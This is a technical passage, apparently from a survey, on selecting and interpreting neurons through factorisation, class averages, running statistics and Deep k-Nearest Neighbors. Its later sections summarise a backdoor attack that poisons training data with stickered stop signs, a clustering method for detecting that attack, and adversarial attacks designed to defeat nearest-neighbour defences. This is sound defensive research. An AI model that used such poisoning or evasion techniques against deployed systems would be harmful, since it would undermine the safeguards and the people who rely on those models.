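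Six rows of $H$ can describe only a limited range of images. Groups fitted to a dog and a cat give little weight to the channels for petals, so even the best $W$ for a flower photograph would leave most of its activations unexplained. Refitting $H$ for each image avoids this, but then group 3 of one image has no connection to group 3 of the next, so a monitoring system can't track a group over time. Fitting $H$ once, offline, on many inputs and with many more groups avoids both problems.

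### How magnitude misleads

Both the sorting and the factorisation treat large activations as important. Summit's always-active channels are a counterexample because their usual level is high, and neuron 1 of the toy layer is one because its output weight is small. In a ReLU network these two causes are related, because multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger on every input without changing the network's output. Neuron 3 in the toy layer would go from an activation of 3 with weight 2 to an activation of 30 with weight 0.2. It would still contribute 6, but it would rank first.

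The same rescaling distorts the neuron groups. NMF minimises squared error, so a channel whose activations are ten times larger counts a hundred times more in the fit, and the groups shift towards that channel. Training doesn't rescale neurons at random, so real layers are unlikely to be this extreme, but the method doesn't correct for differences in scale.

The notebook's output suggests that a group's prominence can differ from its influence. The notebook uses a gradient-based attribution score to estimate that two of the six groups in the dog-and-cat photograph each raise the "Labrador retriever" score by about 3.7, while another lowers it by 2.1. One group lowers the scores for both "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

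### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

Even for a single neuron, whose scale and outgoing weights are the same on every image, one can ask whether high activations are the ones that count. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Their neurons are whole channels. They set each channel to zero in turn, ran the ImageNet validation images through the damaged network, and recorded the impact on every image. Impact is the average of two changes, in accuracy and in loss, each as a share of the network's total. They then ordered the images by how strongly they activated the channel, using the mean over its grid, and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

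$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|},$$

where $I_k(x)$ is the impact of channel $k$ on image $x$, $D$ is the set of images, and $x_{(i)}$ is the image that activates the channel $i$-th most strongly. If every image counted equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact.

| Most activating images | First layer | Last block of layers | All channels |
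|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Oikarinen and Weng concluded that a neuron's impact is spread quite evenly over all inputs. That seems a fair description of the first layer, but it is too strong for the last block, where the most activating 10% of images carry almost four times their share of a channel's impact. Even there, a rule that considers a channel only on those images misses about two thirds of its impact.

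A channel's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its high ones. One channel in the last block responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow channel.

Two features of the experiment probably make the result more even. The impacts are counted as absolute values, so many tiny changes, helpful and harmful, add up instead of cancelling. Setting a channel to zero also removes its usual level, which later layers may rely on even for images where the channel detects nothing special. Replacing the activation with the channel's average would separate this effect from the loss of information specific to the image.

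Later work on language models suggests that strong activations matter more, since Tigges and colleagues could zero most of the weak ones with little loss. This is compatible with the ResNet-50 results, because they removed the weak activations all at once and measured the net change, so small effects in opposite directions could have cancelled. Joint removal is the more relevant test for deciding what to keep, but the ResNet-50 figures are a reason not to rely on top activations alone when explaining what one neuron does.

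### Fitting the groups once, for language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, fitted a factorisation once over many inputs and then tested whether the groups affect the output. They worked on MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons can have negative activations, which rules out ordinary NMF, so they used semi-non-negative factorisation. It writes the activations as

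$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0,$$

where $A$ now has one row per neuron and one column per token. Each column of $Z$ is a neuron group whose weights may have either sign, and $Y$ records how strongly each token uses each group. The updates alternate as before:

$$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top (Y Y^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_- Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+ Y}},$$

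where $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. $Z$ has no sign constraint, so ordinary least squares gives it directly. In the rule for $Y$, the numerator collects whatever pushes an entry up and the denominator whatever pushes it down.

After each update, Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of weights in each group by absolute value, or 5% for the smaller GPT-2. The method therefore selects neurons fairly directly. A Llama-3.1-8B layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, so each group contains about 143 of them. Keeping 5% or 10% generally gave equal or worse results.

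The training text was only 200 generated sentences on 20 concepts, and the main experiments used 100 groups. Offline training on a Llama layer took about 3,300 rounds on average to converge from random starting values and about 1,500 from a clustering of the data. For new text, Shafran and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a token's activations and each stored group, which takes about 14,300 multiplications for 100 groups, compared with billions for the forward pass.

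Two tests compared the groups with the features of sparse autoencoders. In the concept detection test, a language model described each group from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the group's average similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than 75% of the groups scored above zero. The groups did about as well as large public autoencoders, and better than autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features. Scores varied with depth, from about 3.0 in Llama's first layer to 0.5 in its last.

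The steering test gives evidence of how the groups influence the model's output. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one group at seven strengths in both directions, and sampled eight continuations per setting, 112 in all. A language model graded each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency. The groups beat the autoencoders at every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average representation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept.

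The absolute scores are modest. The combined measure, the harmonic mean of the two grades, has a maximum of 2, and the groups' average in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. The groups move the output towards their concept more reliably than the alternatives, but much of the time none of the methods steers well.

In a smaller experiment, grouping neurons revealed a pattern that a ranking of single neurons would not. The groups for the seven weekdays shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered almost all the others.

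It is less clear whether the advantage over autoencoders holds at scale. Shafran and colleagues tested no more than 500 groups, while public autoencoders have tens of thousands of features. They trained their own autoencoders with only 100 features on 200 sentences, and found that these conditions made training unstable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still describes systematic large-scale comparisons as limited. It also lists the computation that large factorisations require as a weakness of ordinary NMF, and notes that NMF's solution is guaranteed to be unique only under conditions such as every feature appearing somewhere in nearly pure form. The toy image meets that condition, since position 1 is all dog and position 2 is all cat.

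## Class averages and clustering: CNNVis and ActiVis

Averaging each channel's activation over each class of photographs reveals always-active channels, such as the five that Hohman and colleagues found, because their averages are roughly the same for every class. This requires labelled data, and the averages describe whole classes, not single photographs.

### CNNVis: one average per neuron and class

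CNNVis is a visual tool for researchers who design image classifiers and want to see what each layer has learned. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe how they developed it over twelve months with six deep learning experts, three of whom were also co-authors. The tool takes in a trained network and the network's training set. A neuron here is a channel, and the formula treats its activation on an image as a single number. If class $c_i$ has $N_i$ training images $s_1^{(i)}, s_2^{(i)}, \dots$, the average activation of neuron $n$ on that class is

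$$a_n(c_i) = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} a_n\big(s_j^{(i)}\big).$$

With $m$ classes, each neuron gets a vector of $m$ averages. Liu and colleagues assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles, so they cluster the neurons of each layer by these vectors, using either K-means or MeanShift. For K-means, the user chooses the number of clusters. The algorithm then assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. MeanShift moves points towards the densest region nearby and determines the number of clusters from the data, which suits users who can't guess it.

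CNNVis shows "several representative neurons that are closer to the cluster centroid" from each cluster. The centroid is the cluster's mean vector, so this rule picks typical neurons, which may not be the strongest. Suppose a cluster holds three neurons whose average activations for dogs and cats are (6, 1), (7, 1) and (11, 1). The centroid is (8, 1), so the tool would show (7, 1) first and (11, 1), the strongest dog neuron, last. Users can make up for this by choosing some classes and fading out the neurons that those classes don't strongly activate.

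Liu and colleagues tested CNNVis on a network with ten convolutional layers and 2,752 channels, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The 50,000 training images produce 137.6 million channel activations. Averaging these by class leaves 27,520 values.

One of the experts used the clusters to compare networks of different depths. He called a cluster "pure" if the image patches that most excite its neurons all come from one class. In the version published in 2017, Liu and colleagues report that a network with seven convolutional layers had many more impure clusters near the top than one with ten. He concluded that a network that is too shallow often can't tell similar classes apart, such as cars and trucks. The evidence is thin, since the error rates were close (11.94% and 11.33%) and he judged purity by eye. A network with twenty layers did worse, at 14.77%. He noticed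 that nearly all the weights in several of its consecutive layers were positive, so ReLU has almost no effect there and the layers are largely redundant. He saw this in the display of the weights, without needing the class averages.

### A neuron that is always active and one that separates the classes

The example below has three neurons and six photographs, three of dogs and three of cats.

| Neuron | Dog photographs | Cat photographs | Dog average | Cat average | Difference |
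|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9, 11 | 8, 9, 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Ranking the neurons by their dog average would put neuron 1 first, but it is highly active for both classes. Neuron 2 separates the classes, as the last column shows.

Clustering the averages doesn't necessarily reveal which neuron separates the classes. K-means with two clusters groups neurons 2 and 3, because (6, 1) is 5.1 away from (1, 2) but 8.9 away from (10, 9). This puts the neuron that separates the classes with one that barely responds to anything. The same could happen in CNNVis, since its vectors are plain averages and a channel's overall level can outweigh its pattern across classes.

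Subtracting each neuron's mean over the classes corrects the grouping in the example. The vectors become (0.5, −0.5), (2.5, −2.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and k-means now groups neurons 1 and 3 and leaves neuron 2 by itself. Some recent selectors make the same subtraction. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) includes Mean Activation Difference, which takes the share of the time a neuron fires for one emotion and subtracts its average share over all emotions. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, also compares group averages to find which neurons respond to particular groups and which respond to all groups alike, a method inspired by neuroscientists' averages of brain signals.

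Neither form of the average measures influence, because both ignore the neuron's outgoing weights.

### ActiVis: a table of neurons against groups of inputs

*ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) lets analysts define their own groups of inputs, rather than using only class labels. The team built the tool at Facebook after design sessions with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some participants studied individual examples they knew well, while others preferred to compare whole categories of data, so ActiVis shows both in one table. Each column is a neuron, and each row is a single input or a group of inputs. A darker cell means a higher activation, averaged over the inputs if the row is a group.

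In one demonstration, a network sorts 5,500 questions into six categories, such as questions about locations or numbers. An analyst can add a row for all questions that contain the word "where" and compare it with the row for the location category. Sorting the columns by the location row puts the neurons with the highest average activations for location questions first, so the table can be used to select neurons. Always-active neurons also come first, but the analyst can spot them because their columns are dark in every row.

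ActiVis computes the average activations for all groups with one matrix multiplication. Let $A$ be the table of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Let $S$ have one row per input and one column per group, with a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product $S^\top A$ holds the sum of each neuron's activations over each group, and dividing by the group sizes gives the averages. For neuron 2 and the dog group above, the sum is 6 + 5 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 18, and dividing by 3 gives 6. An input can belong to any number of groups.

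A class average can hide variation within the class. A neuron that outputs 12 on half of the dog photographs and 0 on the other half has a dog average of 6, the same as neuron 2. When a researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages, Kahng and colleagues first tried adding variances and distributions. Others objected that summaries of single neurons could miss patterns across many neurons, so the final version of ActiVis also has a two-dimensional map that places inputs with similar activations close together.

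Facebook deployed ActiVis on FBLearner Flow, its internal platform for training models. A developer adds three function calls to a model's training code, and the platform provides a link to the tool. Kahng and colleagues ran it on datasets of up to several million inputs and designed it to handle billions. Computing activations for the hundreds of nodes in a large model would take too much time and storage, so developers specify the few they care about, such as the last hidden layer.

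Three employees tried the tool on their own text classifiers in 60-minute sessions. A data scientist found that some neurons never activated and decided to change her training settings. She also saw nearly identical activations for texts with very different content. An engineer who worked on detecting when users need transport valued comparing his own test sentences with the rest of a class. The sessions suggest that the table helps people form hypotheses, but Kahng and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's model improved. They do describe an analyst whose models improve after she finds many inactive neurons, but she is fictional, part of a usage scenario based on conversations with staff.

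### Clustering neurons or clustering inputs

Both tools start from a table of activations by neuron and input, and one can cluster either the neurons or the inputs. CNNVis clusters neurons that have similar activations across classes. Clustering the six photographs by their three activations would instead give groups of photographs.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, cluster inputs to find poisoned training data. In the attack they consider, someone adds photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them to a training set and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. It therefore gives the same label to real speed limit signs and stickered stop signs for different reasons, and Chen and colleagues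 expected the difference to show in the activations.

This method for detecting poisoned training data passes the training set through the network, keeps the activations of the last hidden layer, and handles each label separately. It compresses the activations to ten numbers per input with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components, and splits the inputs into two clusters with k-means. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so a further check is needed to tell whether one of them is suspicious. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one cluster and see how it classifies the images left out. If it assigns most of them to another class, such as stop signs, they are probably poisoned. Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less compute. Clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a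 class with 15% poisoned data usually split 85 to 15.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It was less reliable when *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to triggers that work on normally trained models. The paper used the silhouette score, which measures how well separated two clusters are, and clean sets of images often scored as high as sets that contained triggers.

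Chen and colleagues' method identifies suspicious inputs rather than selecting neurons, and its compression step mixes all the neurons of the layer.

### What the averages cost

Computing class averages takes one forward pass per labelled image, or about 1.2 million passes for InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Sorting the 528 channels of the layer mixed4d into 20 clusters by their 1,000 class averages takes about 10.6 million multiply-adds per round. A hundred rounds take roughly a billion, which is less than a single forward pass.

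Liu and colleagues introduced the averages because clustering the raw activations of millions of images would take too long. By the same count, clustering mixed4d on all 1.2 million images would take about as much arithmetic as 850 forward passes. That is a long wait in an interactive tool, though it is far less arithmetic than the forward passes that produced the activations. Using averages also avoids storing 634 million activations for this one layer.

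All of this is offline work. Once the table exists, finding the neurons for a new photograph requires only the network's prediction and a lookup of that class's row. The drawback is that every photograph classified as a dog gets the same neurons, whatever it shows.

### Updating a mean and a variance one input at a time

A system can compute these averages without keeping the activations. For each neuron and class it stores the mean $\mu$ and the sum of squared distances from the mean, $M_2$, along with one count $n$ per class. When a new activation $a$ arrives, it applies the formulas that B. P. Welford published in 1962:

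$$n \leftarrow n + 1, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{a - \mu_{\text{old}}}{n}, \qquad M_2 \leftarrow M_2 + (a - \mu_{\text{old}})(a - \mu_{\text{new}}).$$

The variance is $M_2/(n-1)$. For neuron 2 and the three dog photographs, the updates run as follows.

| Activation | n | Mean | M₂ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 | 2 | 5.5 | 0 + (5 − 6)(5 − 5.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
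| 7 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 + (7 − 5.5)(7 − 6) = 2 | 1 |

Computing the variance from all three values at once also gives 1. For VGG16's 4,224 channels and 1,000 classes, the means and sums come to about 8.4 million numbers, no matter how long the stream is.

Variance can also be computed by adding up the activations and their squares and subtracting at the end, but this can lose accuracy. The values 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 have a variance of 1. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, rounding their squares makes the subtraction give 0. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses plain sums but keeps them in double precision to reduce the problem. It compares 16,384 sparse autoencoder features before and after a model's weights are rounded to save memory. With about 500,000 tokens, storing every value for both versions would require 16 billion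 numbers, while the five running sums per feature require about 82,000. *SelectInfer* also keeps running totals of activations, but doesn't separate them by class.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, applied Welford's formulas to the neurons of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that takes in both images and text. Its language part has 28 layers of 18,944 MLP neurons, or 530,432 in all. Zhou showed the model 211 photographs for each of four classes (fear, happiness, sadness and neutral scenes) and updated a mean and a variance for every neuron and class, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Zhou did not store the raw activations of most layers for the whole set, but kept those for a sample of 24 inputs to check the running statistics against an exact calculation.

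Zhou then ranked the neurons in four ways. The first divides the difference between a neuron's mean for fear and its mean for neutral scenes by their pooled standard deviation, which is calculated from the variances. The second measures how far the fear mean lies from the mean over all classes. The third uses how often a neuron is among the top 1% of its layer, and the fourth uses how much information its activation gives about the class. Any two of the resulting lists shared at most 3% of their combined neurons, so Zhou merged all four.

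Zeroing the 256 neurons chosen for fear lowered the share of fear photographs that the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, or about nine of the 70 test photographs. The share recognised in the other classes changed by half a point on average, and zeroing 256 random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons therefore had some influence on this task, but they came from the merged ranking, so the result doesn't show that class means alone would have found them.

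Running statistics need much more storage once they cover pairs of neurons. *MidSteer* (2026), a method for steering a model's output, uses Welford's algorithm to track covariances, which record how strongly each pair of units rises and falls together. The storage grows with the square of the number of units, so 5,000 units need 25 million numbers. Processing 50,000 samples with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still took under 30 minutes.

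### A class that has just appeared

A running mean solves the storage problem, but a new class has no labelled examples to average. A classifier can only predict the classes it was trained on, so if foxes start to appear, it may label them as dogs. A system that updates its averages by predicted class would then include foxes in the dog averages. If a neuron averages 6 on 100 dogs and then outputs 0 on 50 foxes, its stored dog average falls to 4. Methods such as OpenMax can use the means of the old classes to flag an input as unfamiliar, but they don't identify which neurons respond to foxes.

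Once someone labels the foxes, a reliable average still requires enough of them. The standard error of a mean, its typical distance from the true value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of examples. Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 4 and its true average is 2 higher for foxes than for dogs, whose average is already well known. With one fox, the standard error is 4, twice the difference. With 15 foxes it is about 1, and with 36 it is about 0.67, a third of the difference.

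Ranking many neurons makes the problem worse. If none of the 530,432 neurons in Zhou's model truly differed between two classes, about 700 would show a difference more than three standard errors above zero by chance, assuming normally distributed errors, which is more than the 256 neurons that Zhou kept. Zhou also repeated the selection on resampled data, and even with 211 photographs per class, only 123 of those 256 neurons appeared in at least 80% of the selected sets.

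Some studies use far fewer examples. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) selects neurons in audio-language models from 15 recordings per class by comparing how often each neuron fires for one class and for the other. It uses only recordings that the model has classified correctly and with confidence, so it can't be applied to a class the model hasn't learned yet.

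## Nearest neighbours: Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

A nearest-neighbour method keeps the activations of every photograph instead of averaging each class into one row of numbers. When a new photograph arrives, the method finds the stored photographs with the most similar activations. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN; Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this at every layer of an image classifier to check whether the training data supports the network's prediction. If the network labels a photograph "dog" but the most similar training photographs are mostly cats, the prediction is suspect.

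### From neighbours to a credibility score

In the offline phase, DkNN runs every training input through the network and stores each layer's activations together with the input's label. A new input then needs one forward pass. At each layer, DkNN finds the $k$ stored inputs with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of activations point in the same direction, whatever their overall size. It writes down the labels of these neighbours as a list $\Omega_\lambda$ for layer $\lambda$. The nonconformity score of input $x$ for a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

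$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j \,\}\right|.$$

A low score means that the training data supports the label, but how low is low enough depends on the network and the data. DkNN therefore uses a calibration set of labelled inputs that the network did not see in training. It computes each one's score for its true label, which gives a collection $A$ of typical scores. For a new input, it then calculates the share of calibration inputs that fit their own label as badly as the new input fits label $j$, or worse:

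$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest share, and that share is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest share.

Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 5, so each photograph has 15 neighbours, and every neighbour is a photograph of a dog or a cat. Ten calibration photographs have scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9.

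| Photograph | Dog and cat neighbours | Score for dog | Score for cat | Share for dog | Share for cat | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 9 and 6 | 6 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Photograph B gets a confidence of 0.9 because "cat" fits it even worse than "dog" does. Its credibility is only 0.2 because "dog" is a poor fit too, so credibility is more useful for spotting unusual inputs.

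Credibility compares an input with ordinary ones and is not the probability that the prediction is right. Rejecting every input with a credibility of 0.1 or less will therefore reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs. DkNN counts only the neighbours' labels and ignores how far away they are. If the training set contains no foxes and a fox's nearest neighbours are all dogs, the prediction "dog" gets high credibility.

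### Locality-sensitive hashing

Finding the exact neighbours means comparing the new input with every stored one. DkNN avoids this with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to fall into the same bucket. It uses the algorithm from *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, 2015), which rotates a vector at random and then finds the positive or negative coordinate axis closest to the result.

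If the rotated vector is (0.2, −0.9, 0.4), its second entry has the largest absolute value and is negative, so the vector goes into the bucket "second axis, negative". A similar vector, (0.3, −0.8, 0.5), goes into the same bucket, and (0.9, 0.3, −0.3) goes into "first axis, positive".

Two similar vectors can still fall into different buckets if they lie on either side of a boundary. The usual remedy is to keep several tables, each with its own random rotation, and to treat a stored input as a candidate if it shares a bucket with the new one in any table. DkNN compares the new input only with these candidates, so it can miss some true neighbours. Adding tables reduces the number it misses but takes more memory and time.

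### Results on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). Their networks were small, with three convolutional layers and one or two fully connected ones. They used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 images, or 850 for the traffic signs. DkNN was about as accurate as the network alone, at 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN and 93.6% against 93.4% on GTSRB.

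Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also tests the networks on images unlike the training data. When the digit classifier was given pictures of letters, DkNN assigned its predictions an average credibility of 6%, while the network's output probability averaged 33%. For the house-number classifier on photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 15% and 52%. These averages are on different scales, since ordinary images have credibilities spread between 0 and 1 but output probabilities mostly above 0.8. A fairer comparison would set a threshold for each score that rejects the same share of ordinary images, then count how many of the unfamiliar images each threshold rejects.

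The neighbours can also help explain a mistake. A ResNet classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", and an earlier study had cited this as evidence of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to find the ten nearest training images with that label. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, often with a ball in the air. This gave Papernot and McDaniel the idea that the ball had influenced the prediction, and they tested it by cropping out the football. The prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours were now all white tennis players on grass. The researchers suggested that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, along with skin colour.

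### Inputs designed to fool the method

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify it. Papernot and McDaniel tried three standard ways of making them. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the network's error, BIM takes many small steps, and CW searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the accuracy of the network alone and then of DkNN.

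| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1%, 54.9% | 9.3%, 28.6% | 12.3%, 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7%, 16.8% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 6.5%, 13.6% |
| CW | 0.7%, 94.4% | 4.7%, 80.5% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

DkNN recovers some of the right answers because the attacks change the activations in early layers only a little, so the neighbours there still belong to the true class. The CW attack changes the image least, which is probably why DkNN does best against it.

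All three attacks target only the network. Papernot and McDaniel also tried one that takes DkNN into account, by changing an image until its first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argued that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, introduced a stronger attack that moves an image towards many training images of the wrong class, at all layers at once. A stored image either counts as a neighbour or doesn't, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and gives the attacker no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. On MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut DkNN's accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%,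 whereas the earlier first-layer attack left it at 88.91%. With changes of up to 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

Most of the altered images had low credibility, but rejecting everything below 0.1 still let through 28% of the successful attacks at the smaller change and 43% at the larger. It also cut accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, a loss of about eight points, roughly what would be expected from how the score is constructed. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a more robust signal than the network's output probability.

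*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) presents an attack that fooled DkNN on all 100 test images with even smaller changes. Most of the nearest-neighbour defences it covers resisted attack better than an ordinary network, but none did as well as adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) combines the two approaches, which raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by 50.42% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 13.34%. Credibility therefore seems useful for inputs that are odd by accident, but a poor defence against an attacker who knows the system and has its training data.

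### Turning neighbours into a ranking of neurons

DkNN returns similar inputs, a label and a measure of trust. It doesn't rank neurons, because cosine similarity combines all of a layer's activations into one number. Using it to select neurons requires splitting that similarity into each neuron's contribution.

One way to select neurons is to find those that put the new photograph closer to its dog neighbours than to its cat neighbours. Suppose a new photograph has activations (10, 6, 0) in the example with three neurons and six photographs from the section on class averages. Its nearest dog by squared distance is (10, 6, 1), and its nearest cat is (10, 2, 3).

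| Neuron | Squared distance to cat | Squared distance to dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 1 | 24 |

Neuron 2 accounts for two thirds of the difference, and the always-active neuron 1 accounts for none of it.

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) gives a general version, which rewrites a nearest-neighbour classifier as a small neural network of linear units followed by pooling layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation can then pass a prediction's score backwards through that network and divide it among the inputs. If the inputs are a layer's activations, every neuron gets a score.

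A simpler step would average each neuron's activation over the 75 neighbours and subtract its average over all stored inputs. This is the class-average method with the neighbours in place of a labelled class, so it gives each photograph its own list of neurons. However, DkNN chose the neighbours for their similarity to the photograph, so their averages will largely reproduce the photograph's own activations. Both steps explain the neighbours' labels, but neither shows whether the chosen neurons influence the network's output.

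### What storage and search cost

Chambers and colleagues judged DkNN too resource-intensive for streams, even with hashing. We can check this using the size of their own streaming system, which reads 47,104 activations per 32 by 32 pixel image from a VGG16 network. Storing these activations for 10,000 images takes 47,104 × 10,000 × 4 bytes, or about 1.9 GB. If the stored vectors all have length one, an exact search needs one multiply-add per stored value, or about 471 million.

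*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) reports that a forward pass of the same kind of network takes about 313 million operations. *SBPF* (2022) gives the same figure to two digits, in multiply-adds. The count for a convolutional layer is the number of filters times the number of input channels, the filter's area and the number of grid positions. The first layer takes 64 × 3 × 9 × 1,024, or 1.8 million, and the second takes 64 × 64 × 9 × 1,024, or 37.7 million. An exact search of 10,000 images therefore takes as much arithmetic as one and a half forward passes, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of stored images.

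| Stored images | Storage | Multiply-adds per search | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 GB | 47 million | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 GB | 471 million | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 9.4 GB | 2.4 billion | 7.5 |
| 1,200,000 | 226 GB | 57 billion | 180 |

The ratio of search computation to forward-pass computation is much higher for small networks. The layer sizes of Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network imply 15,882 activations per image and about 8.6 million multiply-adds per forward pass. An exact search of the 60,000 training images would take about 950 million multiply-adds, equivalent to about 110 forward passes, so they had good reason to use hashing.

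Counting arithmetic operations also understates the search time, because the search has to read the whole 1.9 GB store from memory, whereas VGG16's 15 million weights take up only 60 MB. At 50 GB per second, reading the store takes 38 milliseconds, which is too slow if an image arrives every 15 milliseconds.

Hashing reduces both the arithmetic and the reading if the hash is fast to compute. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) mentions an earlier scheme whose hash takes considerably longer to compute than an exhaustive search of a million points. Even the simple random rotation would take 47,104² (2.2 billion) multiply-adds for one vector of this size, far more than the search it replaces. Practical versions instead use sign flips and fast transforms, which need only a few million operations per rotation.

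Chambers and colleagues' verdict is too sweeping, given these numbers. Searching a store of a few thousand images takes less arithmetic than a forward pass, even without hashing. Their own clustering-based outlier detector also looks for nearby past inputs, though it first compresses the activations to 100 numbers. Approximate search makes very large stores feasible. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that covers more than a billion images, but a store of that size is hard to fit in a car.

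### DeepEverest: searching without storing everything

DkNN always compares whole layers, but a researcher may want to compare images on a few chosen neurons. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) presents a database system that finds the images that activate a group of neurons most strongly, or the images whose activations on that group are most similar to a given image's.

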